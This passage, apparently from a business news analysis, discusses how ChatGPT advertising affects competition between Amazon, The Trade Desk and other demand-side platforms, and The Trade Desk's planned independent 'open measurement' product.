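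Amazon could benefit at The Trade Desk's expense even if Green is right that ChatGPT will take more money from Google search than from the streaming and website ads The Trade Desk buys. A company that wants its streaming, website and ChatGPT ads from one supplier now has another reason to choose Amazon, even if it spends very little on ChatGPT.

The Trade Desk's best response may be independent measurement. Green promised an "open measurement" product by the end of 2026, which the company is pitching to advertisers who don't want Amazon and Google to measure how well their own ads perform. Access to ChatGPT no longer distinguishes StackAdapt and other DSPs that already sell ChatGPT ads from Amazon, so they will have to compete on fees, service and the quality of their reports.
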